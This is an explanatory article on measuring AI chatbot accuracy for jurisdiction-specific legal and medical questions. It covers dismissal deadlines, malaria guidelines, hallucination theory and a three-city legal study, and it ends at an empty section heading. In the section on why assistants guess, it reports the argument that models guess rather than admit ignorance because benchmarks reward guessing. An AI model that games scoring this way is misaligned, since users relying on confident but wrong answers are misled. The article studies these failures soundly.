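# Measuring AI reliability on legal and medical questions outside well-represented jurisdictions

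## Questions whose right answer depends on where they are asked

People ask chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about dismissals, evictions, fevers and prescriptions. Many of the answers are correct only within one jurisdiction, meaning a country, state, province or city with its own binding law or official standards of care. The same answer can be right for a reader in London and wrong for one in Nairobi. Researchers who measure reliability across jurisdictions want to know how often this happens, where it happens, and whether the chatbot warns the user.

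A worker whose dismissal took effect on 2 November 2026 might ask how long they have to bring an unfair dismissal claim. In Australia they have 21 days, under section 394 of the *Fair Work Act 2009*, published by the free law library AustLII. The count starts the day after the dismissal, according to the Fair Work Ombudsman's *Unfair dismissal*, so the last day is 23 November 2026. In Great Britain the worker has six months less one day to notify Acas, the public conciliation service, according to its *Employment tribunal time limits*, so the last day is 1 May 2027. In Kenya the limit for going to court is three years. The judge in *Dzombo v Kenya Power & Lighting Company Limited* (2026), reported by Kenya Law, held that a worker dismissed on 14 April 2022 had until 13 April 2025. By the same count, this worker would have until 1 November 2029.

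Medicine has questions of the same kind. Suppose a patient has malaria from *Plasmodium falciparum*, the most dangerous of the malaria parasites, without signs of severe disease. The guidelines of the World Health Organization, WHO (2025), recommend any of six artemisinin-based combinations, each of which pairs a fast-acting artemisinin drug with a partner. National authorities are more specific:

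- In the United States the preferred treatment is artemether-lumefantrine, and CDC's *Treatment of Uncomplicated Malaria* extended the course to five days as of 2026.
- In most of India it is artesunate with sulfadoxine-pyrimethamine, under NCVBDC's *National Drug Policy 2013*, issued by the national centre for diseases that insects spread. A flow chart from the same programme under its earlier name, NVBDCP, has artemether-lumefantrine for the north-eastern states, over three days.
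- In Honduras it is chloroquine with primaquine, according to an undated country profile from the Pan American Health Organization, PAHO.

Chloroquine is a correct answer for treating *P. falciparum* malaria in Honduras, but it would be dangerous in most other countries, where the parasite now resists the drug. The CDC still accepts chloroquine for infections acquired in Haiti, the Dominican Republic and Central America west of the Panama Canal.

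*Place Matters* (Curran, Sporne and colleagues, 2025) cites surveys from Czechia, the United Kingdom and California as evidence that ordinary people increasingly use chatbots for personal legal problems. Chatbots are free or inexpensive, and they tailor their replies to the individual's situation. All three places are wealthy, so the surveys do not show how many people in Kenya, India or Honduras do the same. People who cannot afford a lawyer have the most to gain from chatbots but are also the least able to spot a plausible mistake.

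### What makes a legal answer authoritative

A statute is usually the place to start, but it seldom settles a question alone. Ministers issue regulations that bring its provisions into force or fill in the details, later legislatures amend or repeal it, and courts decide what its words mean in situations the drafters did not foresee. A government guidance page may summarise all of this correctly, but a tribunal applies the law itself.

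Britain's time limit shows that the right answer can depend on whether an amendment is in force. The official online text of the *Employment Rights Act 1996*, current to 10 September 2026, still had a three-month limit in section 111, although Parliament had already passed the Employment Rights Act 2025 to double it. According to didlaw's *Extending time limits from three months to six months* (2026), a law firm's note from June, the government had yet to publish the regulations that would bring the relevant schedule into force. The schedule also left out some claims, including breach of contract, and the government was using further regulations to add them. A trade union notice of 21 October, CWU Eastern No5 Branch's *Changes to the Employment Rights Act with effect from 1st October 2026* (2026), treats the longer limit as already in effect for events from 1 October onwards.

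A British worker whose dismissal took effect on 30 September 2026 has until 29 December to bring an unfair dismissal claim, while a colleague dismissed one day later has until 31 March 2027. "Three months" is the right answer only for the first worker, so a test question about this deadline has to specify the date of dismissal as well as the place. "The UK" is too broad a place, because section 111 of the Employment Rights Act 1996 extends to England, Wales and Scotland but not to Northern Ireland.

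The Kenyan case depended on when the time limit started to run. Section 89 of Kenya's Employment Act bars a claim unless the worker brings it within three years of "the act, neglect or default". The worker, a technician at the power company, had a year to appeal internally against his dismissal and was also waiting for a related criminal trial to end. He argued that his claim was in time. The judge relied on an earlier Court of Appeal decision that time runs from the end of employment, whether or not the worker has a right of appeal. The ruling gives the filing date as both 16 and 19 April 2025, and the claim was a few days late on either date. The court had no power to extend the period. Australia's Fair Work Commission can extend its 21-day limit in exceptional circumstances, though this seldom helps. *Timeliness matters* (Alston, 2026) reports a claim that the Commission dismissed in January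 2026 because the worker had missed the deadline without a sufficient reason.

Correct citations of the same rule can give different section numbers. Kenyan courts long referred to the three-year rule as section 90, and the judge in the technician's case wrote "section 90 [89]" when citing an older decision. Another judgment from the same week, Kenya Law's *Mwai v Bikash Carriers* (2026), still uses section 90. A grader whose answer key lists only one of these numbers would mark a correct citation as wrong if it used the other.

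Many rules that matter in daily life differ even within a country. Curran and colleagues note that family, employment and tenancy law often varies by province or county. They named cities rather than countries in their test questions so that local ordinances, such as those on planning and traffic, would apply.

### What makes a medical answer authoritative

Clinical standards are less binding than statutes. A national guideline is a recommendation from a health ministry or professional body, and a clinician may have good reason to depart from it for a particular patient, but it is the nearest thing an evaluator has to a local rule. An evaluator can also consult the essential medicines list, a government's list of the drugs that its health system should keep available. Recommending an effective treatment is useless if no pharmacy in the country stocks it. Artemether-lumefantrine is the only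 one of WHO's six recommended malaria combinations available in the United States, so a chatbot that recommended one of the other five to a patient there would be giving sound international guidance that the patient could not follow.

Treatment guidelines also depend on local patterns of disease, which change. Kenya relied for years on artemether-lumefantrine to treat malaria. In Siaya county, the drug's effectiveness fell from 97.8 per cent in 2011 to 88.5 per cent in 2017, according to a health official's figures published in April by The Star (2026), a Kenyan newspaper. In response, the ministry planned to rotate several approved combinations from October 2026, starting in the counties with the most malaria. The Star names five of these counties, while Citizen Digital's *Kenya rolls out new malaria treatment strategy in four counties* lists four. Under the new policy, a patient may correctly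 be given one drug in March and another in June, so an answer key with a single drug name would no longer be enough.

A medical question can also involve two places. An American doctor treating a traveller follows American guidance, but that guidance bases the choice of drug partly on where the traveller caught the infection. A user who types only "I'm in Chicago and I have malaria" hasn't said where they caught it, and the right answer depends on that.

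Guidelines also differ for reasons other than biology or supply. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) compares guidelines for osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bone. American and German-speaking doctors both try to identify patients at high risk of fracture. The Americans combine bone density with a risk calculator that uses about ten variables, while the German-speaking countries use a tool with roughly fifty variables beyond bone density, age and gender. Bui and colleagues attribute the difference to social and economic conditions and preference, as well as evidence. A drug, by contrast, acts in the body the same way everywhere. The researchers found no medical test set that separates questions with one answer worldwide from questions whose answer may properly vary.

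### How a language model answers, and how researchers score it

A language model learns by predicting the next word in an enormous quantity of text. At each step it assigns probabilities to the possible next words, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the word that actually came next a little more probable. After many repetitions the parameters hold a great deal of factual information, but not as documents the model can look up. They tend to encode statements that recur in many sources more strongly than rare ones. This is one reason to expect more errors about a thinly represented jurisdiction, meaning one whose laws or clinical standards appear rarely, or in few independent sources, in the training data. The training data also stops at some date. For a model trained before October 2026, it would mention Britain's three-month limit far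 more often than the limit that replaced it.

Researchers call an answer closed-book when the model gives it from training alone, with no search and no supplied document. With retrieval, software finds documents and gives them to the model when it answers. Retrieval can supply a rule that the model never learned, but the answer then depends on the quality of the document. A system that had stored the September copy of section 111 would give the model an official text with the wrong limit for a worker dismissed in November.

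Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with an answer key and a scoring rule. Accuracy is the share of answers that the rule counts as correct. Whoever writes the answer key also chooses a jurisdiction, knowingly or not. Bui and colleagues describe two medical benchmarks whose makers translated a Spanish licensing exam into other languages and kept the Spanish physicians' answers as correct in every language. They also describe an evaluation of a health chatbot for women in India that used scoring criteria from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark. Under those criteria, India-specific diet advice lost points because it did not match a list of fish sold in the American market. In such cases, a model may score low because its answer was correct for the user's location.

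"Hallucination" has no settled definition. For legal work, Curran and colleagues use Dahl and colleagues' definition, "a factual infidelity between an LLM's response and the controlling legal landscape". This covers any false statement of the law, whether or not the model cites a source for it. The word is also used more narrowly, for made-up cases and studies. The two uses give very different rates, so a reported rate is hard to interpret without knowing which one the study used.

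Confidence is how sure the model is, or appears to be. A researcher can ask the model for a percentage, or repeat the question and see whether the answer changes. Curran and colleagues asked each question ten times and recorded how often the most common reply was repeated word for word. Calibration is how closely the model's confidence matches how often it is right. Abstention means declining to answer, or saying that no rule exists or that the model does not know. It can be the best available response. It can also be correct, because some places have no written law on a given problem, and Curran and colleagues invited the models to say so where that was the case.

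### Three ways of failing

Suppose a Kenyan worker asks a chatbot how long she has to sue over her dismissal. The simplest failure is that the model lacks the local rule. It may wrongly guess two years, or give general advice to act quickly that would fit any country. The wrong guess is easy to detect with an accuracy score. The vague reply is harder to score because it contains no errors, even though she can't use it.

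Models can also fabricate authority by citing a case, article, guideline or study that does not exist or does not say what they attribute to it. Curran and colleagues give an example of the second kind from Sydney. Asked what happens when a defendant flees before a final court date, a model cited section 176(1) of a real New South Wales statute and summarised it as a power to issue an arrest warrant. The section concerns applications to the Supreme Court by offenders whose parole or correction orders the authorities have revoked. A reader who checked only that the statute existed would have missed the error.

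The model may instead make a substitution error, giving a real rule from one jurisdiction as the answer for another. If it tells the Kenyan worker that she has 21 days, it has given her the Australian rule. The reply may not look wrong, because the rule is real and tribunals elsewhere apply it.

Telling these failures apart takes knowledge of the local system. A model that answers "three months" may have borrowed the old British limit or confused two Kenyan procedures, since Kenya has a three-month limit for complaints to a labour officer. Sheriaplex's *Section 45 of Employment Act CAP 226*, an unofficial copy, also reproduces section 47 of the Act, which sets that limit. Right answers can be ambiguous too. A model that named artemether-lumefantrine for every country would be correct for the United States and for India's north-eastern states without any knowledge of Indian policy.

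Errors of the same kind can do different amounts of harm, but an accuracy score counts each as one wrong answer. A Kenyan worker who mistakenly believes she has 21 days to bring a claim will hurry and probably lose nothing, while an Australian who believes he has three years will lose his claim. Similarly, treating malaria in Honduras with artemether-lumefantrine departs from the policy in PAHO's profile of the country, but the drug is still effective, whereas chloroquine given to a patient infected in Kenya would probably leave the parasite alive.

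## What it means for a jurisdiction to be thinly represented, and why that causes errors

More exactly, a jurisdiction is thinly represented if, for a large share of its rules, few documents in a model's training data correctly state the rule in its current form. Copies of one text count as a single document. Outsiders cannot make this count for a commercial model whose developer keeps the training data secret, and nobody has established how low is too low. The definition still helps to distinguish the causes of errors.

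Often few documents exist, because a small country has fewer lawyers, journalists and patient groups to write about its rules. Even where documents are plentiful, they may be copies. A statute may appear on a government site and ten others, but *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) notes that developers make significant efforts to remove duplicates from training data, so the eleven pages may count as one. Judgments, law-firm notes and news reports are more likely to survive this filtering because each words the rule differently.

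Some rules exist only on paper or behind a paywall. If a government prints a ministerial order in a gazette and never scans it, every lawyer in the capital may know the order, but it won't be in the web text used to train a model. Developers can buy access to paid databases, but they have less reason to do so for a small market.

Competing text can also crowd out a rule. Outdated versions may outnumber the current one, as with Britain's unfair dismissal deadline. Commentators soon write a great deal about such a change in a well-covered jurisdiction, but elsewhere there may be only a single notice of it and twenty years of older material. Text about a large neighbour can also crowd out a small state's rules. If the two share a language and a legal tradition, most of the text that resembles the small state's law is about the neighbour.

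### Hard cases

Liechtenstein is one of the richest countries in the world, but it has only about 40,000 people. It took much of its civil law from Austria and Switzerland. Even if it published every statute online, it could still be thinly represented, because few people write about its law and most German-language legal text concerns larger countries.

Even a populous country is thinly represented if its courts and ministries put little online and few others write about its rules. Nigeria has more than three times as many people as the United Kingdom. *NaijaFacts* (2026) tested models' factual knowledge of Nigeria, the United States and the United Kingdom. When asked in English, the models answered about half of the questions on the United States and the United Kingdom correctly, and their accuracy on Nigeria was 30 percentage points lower. The test covers general facts rather than law,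 but it shows that a large population does not guarantee good coverage.

A country can be too broad a unit for judging coverage. Australia is well covered overall, yet Curran and colleagues found models much less reliable on a New South Wales tenancy statute than on a federal employment statute. Coverage can also differ by subject. Kenya's courts publish judgments online, but news reports of its new malaria policy conflict. An evaluator should therefore judge separately how well a place's law and medicine are represented.

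### Document counts and accuracy

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured how accuracy on a question varies with the number of relevant training documents, using models with public training data. They ran software over 2.1 terabytes of text to record which people, places and things each document mentioned. They then counted the documents that mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about the city where Dante was born. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25 per cent of trivia questions correctly when around ten documents mentioned both, and more than 55 per cent when around 10,000 did.

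People who had the background text in front of them did best on questions about the rarest facts, which suggests that these questions are not harder in themselves. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had many relevant documents in the first training run, but changed little on those that had few, because the model already did poorly on them. The researchers conclude that the link between the number of relevant documents and accuracy is likely causal.

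Their counts were rough, because in a sample of 300 documents, 33 per cent contained enough information to answer the question and another 27 per cent contained something relevant. Simpler counts of documents that mentioned only one of the two names did worse, and no longer predicted accuracy when the names appeared together in fewer than five documents. The number of web pages about Kenya may therefore be a poor predictor of whether a model has learned the country's three-year limit for employment claims.

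Newer models show a similar pattern. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. They used an automated service to check whether the references were real, and used the number of published works on a topic as a proxy for its presence in the training data. In 37 of the 38 models, quality tended to be higher on topics with more publications. Among 16 models of known size, size alone explained 42 per cent of the variation in quality, and topic coverage explained another 18 per cent.

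Smith and colleagues explain this with a theory of how models store facts. A model has fewer internal dimensions than facts to store, so the facts overlap and interfere. A fact that recurs often in training leaves a signal strong enough to stand out from this noise. Larger models have less noise, so they can recover rarer facts. Interference could also explain how a large neighbour causes errors. Smith and colleagues cite work by Yin and colleagues in which frequent knowledge suppressed related but rarer facts.

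The evidence for the theory is indirect. The study is correlational and covers only references in English. Its lead author co-founded the checking service, although his co-authors tested it against human judgement without him.

### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala gave a mathematical reason to expect a model to make errors about rarely stated facts, even if its training text contains no errors. Their theorem concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts. Kenya's three-year limit is arbitrary because the legislature could have chosen two years or four.

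The argument uses an old method for estimating what a sample has missed. If many facts in a sample appear only once, more documents will probably contain many new ones. The share of documents whose fact appears nowhere else in the sample is an estimate of the chance that the next document will contain an unseen fact.

Suppose the model is calibrated, meaning here that the probabilities it assigns to statements match how often such statements occur in real text. It must then give unseen statements about as much total probability as they have in real text. Because nothing in the training data separates the true unseen statements from the false ones, and the false ones are far more numerous, almost all of that probability goes to false statements.

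Their simplest result holds with at least 99 per cent probability:

hallucination rate ≥ once-only rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

Here *n* is the number of training documents, and the once-only rate is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by *n*. The proof assumes that each document contains at most one fact, that every document is true, that the world does not change, and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. It covers text the model generates without being asked a question. Errors and outdated rules in the training data are separate causes of mistakes.

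In an invented example, a separate model is trained on each of two legal systems. In each system, 1,000 arbitrary provisions appear at least once in the training documents, and an unknown number never appear. Of the 1,000, 5 per cent appear only once in the well-covered system, compared with 40 per cent in the thinly represented one. The once-only rate also depends on how often the other provisions appear, so the figures in the table are based on an assumed 20 appearances each in the first system and three each in the second.

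| | Well-covered system | Thinly represented system |
|---|---|---|
| Provisions that appear once | 50 | 400 |
| Other provisions | 950, 20 times each | 600, 3 times each |
| Training documents (*n*) | 19,050 | 2,200 |
| Once-only rate | 0.26% | 18.2% |
| Once-only rate minus 7/√n | below zero | 3.3% |

The once-only rate is about 70 times higher in the second system, although the share of provisions that appear once is only eight times higher. With so few documents, subtracting the last term of the formula leaves no guaranteed minimum for the first system and one of about 3 per cent for the second, before the other two subtractions. The provisions that appear once are used to estimate how much the model never saw, and are not necessarily the ones it gets wrong.

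Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the theorem to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". In their informal summary, if 20 per cent of birthdays appear only once in the training data, a model is expected to make errors on at least 20 per cent of birthdays. By this rule, the two legal systems would have error rates of at least 5 and 40 per cent. The formal version does not guarantee those figures because, as before, it divides by the number of training examples.

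The newer theorem also gives a weaker bound when a question has few plausible wrong answers, because the bound subtracts two divided by the number of wrong answers. A birthday has 364 wrong answers, so the bound falls by about half a percentage point. If a time limit is nearly always one of ten round numbers, it has nine wrong answers and the bound falls by 22 points, more than the second system's once-only rate. The theorem therefore suits case citations better than deadlines. *Innovation* (2026) identifies a related weakness in the original result: one form of it provides no guarantee once the training set is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements.

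Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for models to make errors about facts that appear several times in their training data. They expected academic references to be such facts, since authors and indexes repeat them, and suggested that models may fabricate references because their capacity is limited. Smith and colleagues' results fit that suggestion. In the Llama family, the share of references that passed every check rose from 30 per cent at 8 billion parameters to 72 per cent at 405 billion. A small model may likewise fail to retain a legal rule that its training data states several times.

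### Why assistants guess

The theorem applies to base models, which have learned from text but have not yet been tuned into assistants. An assistant need not make these errors. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system could answer a fixed list of questions from a database and reply "I don't know" to everything else. They argue that assistants still guess because benchmarks reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

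Suppose a model has a 30 per cent chance of being right about Kenya's time limit. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns none, guessing has an expected score of 0.3 and abstaining scores zero. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 50 per cent, the penalty is one point, so the same guess has an expected score of −0.4 and abstaining is better.

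Marking answers only as right or wrong probably does most harm in thinly represented jurisdictions, where models have the most reason to be unsure. Giving a model access to search does not remove the incentive to guess, because a guess still scores better than an abstention when the search finds nothing reliable. The paper argues from the scoring rules and does not test whether changing them makes models abstain more, so it is uncertain how much of the guessing comes from benchmarks.

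### Proxies for secret training data

Researchers who cannot count the documents in a model's training data have to rank jurisdictions by something they can observe, and population is the easiest to find. Curran and colleagues suggest that models may have done better on Los Angeles than on Sydney partly because California has 39 million people and New South Wales 8 million, though they did not test this. But in the same study, the models made more errors about London than about Los Angeles, even though England has more people than California.

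The amount of text a population produces also depends on wealth, schooling and internet access. *TiEBe* (2025), a benchmark of over 23,000 questions about notable events in 23 regions, found that accuracy correlated with GDP, human development and years of schooling. These three measures tend to rise together, so the correlations cannot show which of them matters, or whether they matter only because richer places produce more text.

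Web crawls are closer to real training data, but published figures usually divide them by language. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) examined FineWeb2, an open collection of more than 4 billion web documents, excluding English. African languages made up less than 0.5 per cent of it, compared with 13.3 per cent for Russian and 7 per cent for French. These figures reveal little about how well each jurisdiction is represented. Kenya's Employment Act is in English, so the African-language share does not include it, while the French share combines text about France, Senegal and Quebec.

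Wikipedia's size has the same problem and also depends on how active its volunteers are. In June 2025, 53 of its 341 active language editions were in African languages, and together they held less than 5 per cent of its more than 65 million articles. Egyptian Arabic ranked first among African languages on Wikipedia, but Moroccan Arabic ranked first in FineWeb2. Across 14 African languages, Azime and colleagues found that the model GPT-4o sorted texts by topic more accurately in languages with more FineWeb2 text. The rank correlation was 0.85, but they advise caution because the sample was small. The result also concerns the language of the text, so it is not evidence of the model's accuracy on any country's law.

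The number of judgments online measures legal text directly, but it depends on how often people sue, whether courts publish their decisions and how much the legal system relies on precedent. A thousand judgments may cover only the same few provisions. The count also doesn't measure how much text is available on clinical guidelines.

*NaijaFacts* also provides evidence against using the raw volume of text to measure representation. The United States is far more present online than the United Kingdom, yet models' scores on the two countries were within about one point of each other. The paper concludes that online prominence cannot explain the 30-point deficit for Nigeria. One pair of rich countries is not enough to establish that, because extra text may matter more for countries that have little of it.

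Searching an open text collection for the rule itself would be better than any of these proxies. An evaluator could count the documents that mention Kenya, dismissal and the three-year limit together, much as Kandpal and colleagues counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. Their results give some reason to think that such counts would carry over to secret training data. Document counts for trivia questions ranked in nearly the same order in all five collections they compared, with correlations from 0.87 to 0.97, but the same may not be true of statutes from small countries.

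### Geographic gaps in older and newer models

*WorldBench* (Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi, 2024) tested 20 models released in 2023 on 11 World Bank statistics, such as population and maternal mortality, for about 200 countries. Relative error, the difference between the model's figure and the true one divided by the larger of the two, averaged about 0.32 for North America and for Europe and Central Asia. It was roughly 1.5 times as high for sub-Saharan Africa, and the gap between high-income and low-income countries was similar. Every model showed geographic gaps. The averages exclude the roughly 11 per cent of replies from which no number could be extracted, so they do not reflect how often models declined to answer.

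More recent studies found gaps on other tasks. *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions* (2025) found that every model checked statements from the Global North more accurately than statements from the Global South. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) asked models questions about particular regions in both the original language and English. Models missed 13.6 per cent of these facts in both languages, which points to missing knowledge rather than difficulty with the language. The share exceeded 30 per cent for a few countries. Among countries with many questions, it was highest for Ghana and Nigeria.

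Rankings of individual countries are less dependable than these broad patterns. *Evaluating Geographic Lexical Knowledge in Large Language Models Across 21 Spanish-Speaking Countries* (2026) tested models on regional Spanish vocabulary. For most models, the ranking of countries differed between yes/no and multiple-choice questions, and for three models the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.04. A ranking of jurisdictions based on a single question format might likewise change under another format.

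Larger models recall more rare facts, but they still do worse on some regions. Smith and colleagues found that larger models could recall more obscure papers. Those that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. *ListQA* (2026), which tests lists of facts taken from Wikipedia, found that models of every family and size did worst on African and Asian content. North American material makes up 78 per cent of that benchmark, so the overall score hides this weakness.

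The largest model of known size that Smith and colleagues studied, DeepSeek V4 Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters. It scored 0.90 on climate change, a topic with about 1.2 million published works, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with 32. They estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the second topic. Such estimates vary widely. In 2022, Kandpal and colleagues estimated that high accuracy on rare trivia would require between a quadrillion and over a quintillion parameters. The two DeepSeek scores exaggerate the overall pattern, because across all 24 topics the model's quality had almost no correlation with the number of publications (0.02). A model of this size may do well on moderately covered jurisdictions and still fail on those with only a few dozen relevant documents.

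## How to ask the same question of two places

Suppose a model correctly answers 90 per cent of questions about one country's law and 70 per cent of those about another's. The model may be less accurate on the second country's law, or the second set of questions may be harder. The difference in scores measures a gap in reliability between the jurisdictions only if the questions are comparable and in the same language.

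Bodies of law are hard to match because they differ in size and arrangement. *AI for Statutory Simplification* (Hariri and Ho, 2025) found 4,700 sections in Illinois's code but nearly 160,000 in California's. Random samples of sections from the two codes would cover different subjects at different levels of detail. Medical rules are also hard to match. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) tested 28 models on 142 questions about Australian clinical rules, and the best model scored 92.7 per cent. Without a matching set of questions about Canada's rules, we can't tell from that score whether the model knows Australia's rules better or worse than Canada's.

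### Holding the problem fixed

Comparative lawyers faced this difficulty long before language models existed. Their best-known answer, functionalism, is to start from a practical problem and compare how different legal systems solve it. Michaels (2006) explains in *The Functional Method of Comparative Law* that a comparison needs a constant. Legal institutions vary from country to country, so the problem has to be that constant.

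One of Michaels's examples is compensation for accident victims, which one country may provide through lawsuits and another through insurance. An evaluator can ask how an injured pedestrian can recover the cost of treatment, and the question works in both countries. Asking about the rule for suing a careless driver would give a poor comparison, because in the second country the victim's money comes from insurance. Michaels calls lawsuits and insurance functionally equivalent here, which means only that they solve this one problem. They may differ in every other respect, including how well they deter careless driving.

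Konrad Zweigert wrote the short textbook chapter that became the standard account of the method. He advised comparatists who found no equivalent rule abroad to check whether they had phrased their question in terms of the problem and whether they had searched widely enough. The same checks are useful when a model, or the person writing the answer key, finds no law on a test question.

Critics object that problems are not universal either. A society without capital markets, for instance, does not have the problem of protecting shareholders. Restating a problem more generally may reveal an analogous one elsewhere, but a problem as general as keeping society stable does not help in comparing consumer law. Michaels also considers the method weak for deciding which country's law is better, but that matters little here because the evaluator is judging the model, not the laws.

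In medicine, the evaluator can keep the patient the same across countries. The same adult with uncomplicated malaria can appear in a test for the United States, India and Honduras, with a different correct drug in each. Many of Epstein's questions need rewording before they suit other countries. Some ask whether a doctor needs prior authority to prescribe a drug under Australia's Pharmaceutical Benefits Scheme, which subsidises medicines. A version for other countries would ask whether the health system will pay for the drug and what the doctor must do first. In some places, the correct answer would be that the patient pays.

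### One hundred problems in three cities

Curran and colleagues applied functionalism to language models. They selected 100 posts from r/legaladvice, a Reddit forum where people describe their legal problems. The posts were split evenly among four topics: housing, employment, family matters, and crime or traffic. The researchers rewrote each post as a scenario of one or two sentences followed by a question. They removed anything that revealed the location, such as the names of courts or the abbreviation "DMV", the American office that licenses drivers. They then set every scenario in Los Angeles, London and Sydney, where the laws are all in English.

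The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which powered popular chatbots in late 2024. The prompt asked for an answer, an exact reference to a supporting law, and a summary of the law at that reference. Each model answered each question ten times, and the researchers evaluated the most frequent reply, which gave them 900 replies in all.

Two of the researchers, both lawyers who had practised, looked up the references and compared the summaries with the actual text. They labelled a summary accurate if it was right in all essential respects, a minor hallucination if it was right in most, and a major hallucination otherwise. They used a fourth label, "no law", when a model replied that no written law applied. In one minor hallucination, a model correctly told a Los Angeles tenant that the landlord had 21 days to return a deposit, but cited subsection (g)(1) of section 1950.5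 of the California Civil Code instead of (h)(1).

Both lawyers labelled about a quarter of the replies so that the researchers could check their agreement. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when graders agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree, was 0.66. By convention this is substantial agreement, but the two lawyers still disagreed about a fair number of replies. Each lawyer graded an equal share from every city, so one lawyer being stricter can't explain the gap between cities.

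Across the three models, the hallucination rate was 45 per cent in Los Angeles, 55 per cent in London and 61 per cent in Sydney. For major hallucinations, the rates were 24, 37 and 46 per cent. Differences this large would be very unlikely if location had no effect, though the researchers tested this as if the 900 replies were independent, when each scenario appears nine times. Every model did best in Los Angeles, but the order of London and Sydney is less certain because GPT-4o did slightly worse in London.

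Only 0.5 per cent of the models' replies cited a law that did not exist. In the other hallucinations, the cited section did not exist or the summary did not match it. All three models cited the same law for a scenario about 40 per cent of the time, but the same provision within it only 8 per cent of the time.

In Sydney, models cited the federal Fair Work Act 33 times and were wrong in 39 per cent of those replies, but they cited the New South Wales Residential Tenancies Act 32 times and were wrong every time. Curran and colleagues suggest that the training data contains more about the federal act because it applies across Australia. The subject could also matter, since housing had the highest hallucination rate in all three cities. But that rate was 79 per cent in Sydney and 55 per cent in Los Angeles, so the subject alone doesn't explain Sydney's result.

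On employment questions, Sydney's rate was 41 per cent, compared with 43 per cent in Los Angeles and 48 per cent in London. An evaluator who had tested only employment law would have concluded that Sydney was at no disadvantage. The gap between jurisdictions therefore depends on the mix of subjects tested, so an evaluation should report each subject separately.

The researchers grouped the replies by how many of the ten attempts matched, as a rough measure of confidence. Groups with more matches had fewer hallucinations. The rank correlation was −0.89, and −0.94 for major hallucinations. These figures compare the average rates of ten groups, so they overstate how well repetition predicts whether a particular reply is right. For GPT-4o alone, the correlation was −0.60.

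### When the model replies that there is no law

The published rates divide hallucinations by all replies, including the 86 that said no law applied, so a model that replied "no law" to every question would have a hallucination rate of zero. Gemini gave 75 of those 86 replies. The table below uses the paper's counts to show how much these replies affect the comparison. Each row covers 100 replies.

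| City and model | "No law" replies | Hallucinations, share of all replies | Hallucinations, share of replies that cite a law | Accurate summaries, share of all replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles: Claude | 0 | 45% | 45% | 55% |
| Los Angeles: GPT-4o | 1 | 43% | 43% | 56% |
| Los Angeles: Gemini | 25 | 48% | 64% | 27% |
| London: Claude | 1 | 57% | 58% | 42% |
| London: GPT-4o | 4 | 58% | 60% | 38% |
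| London: Gemini | 26 | 49% | 66% | 25% |
| Sydney: Claude | 0 | 65% | 65% | 35% |
| Sydney: GPT-4o | 5 | 55% | 58% | 40% |
| Sydney: Gemini | 24 | 63% | 83% | 13% |

Leaving out the "no law" replies raises Gemini's rate in Los Angeles from 48 to 64 per cent, where it was already the worst model by a small margin. In London, Gemini goes from best to worst. Over all three cities, its rate rises from 53 to 71 per cent, while the other two models stay below 57. The cities stay in the same order, with new rates of 50 per cent for Los Angeles, 61 for London and 68 for Sydney.

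Neither way of counting is right in every case, because the label records only that the model replied "no law", and that reply may be correct. Claude cited a law for every Los Angeles scenario, so Gemini probably missed a law in some of the 25 where it replied "no law", but Claude may also have cited irrelevant laws. A local lawyer could record in advance which scenarios have no applicable law, so that "no law" is scored as correct for those and as an error for the rest.

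"I don't know" responses need to be counted separately. Epstein reports the share of questions each model answered correctly, answered incorrectly and declined, along with its accuracy on the questions it answered. Claude Haiku 5.5 was right on 55 per cent of all questions but on 69 per cent of those it answered, because it declined a fifth of them. It gave fewer wrong answers than ten models with higher overall accuracy. Epstein treats wrong answers as the main safety measure, because a clinic can pass a declined question to a person.

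Accuracy on answered questions can hide a jurisdiction gap if a model abstains more often about one place. For example, a model might answer 95 of 100 questions about one country and get 76 right, then answer 50 of 100 about another and get 40 right. Its accuracy on answered questions would be 80 per cent for both, but people in the second country would get a correct answer only about half as often.

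### Tidy codes and American problems

Besides coverage in the training data, the way California organizes its law could also help explain the better results for Los Angeles. California gathers much of its law into large codes with obvious names, so a model has fewer laws to choose from and is less likely to pick the wrong one. The models cited 37 different laws for Los Angeles, 62 for Sydney and 78 for London. Family questions in Los Angeles often led to the California Family Code, whereas in London the models had to choose among several laws, such as the Child Support Act 1991 and the Children Act 1989.

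This cannot explain why the models did better in London than in Sydney, since they cited more laws for London. It also doesn't fit their errors, which usually concerned the section or its contents, because a large code has more sections to confuse. The counts are also an imperfect measure of how codified the law is, because they include laws that the models cited by mistake. A better measure would be the number of laws in an answer key written by local lawyers. Even then, three cities are too few to separate the effect of codification from that of coverage.

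The choice of problems may also have favoured Los Angeles. Removing place names from a post does not remove the legal assumptions behind it. The scenario about the late deposit asks how long the landlord can keep the money, which makes sense in California. In New South Wales, a landlord must lodge the tenant's bond with a state agency, so the better question is how the tenant claims it back. Evaluators could reduce this bias by collecting problems from every place they test and asking each problem about all of those places.

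### The same facts under Chinese, Californian and German law

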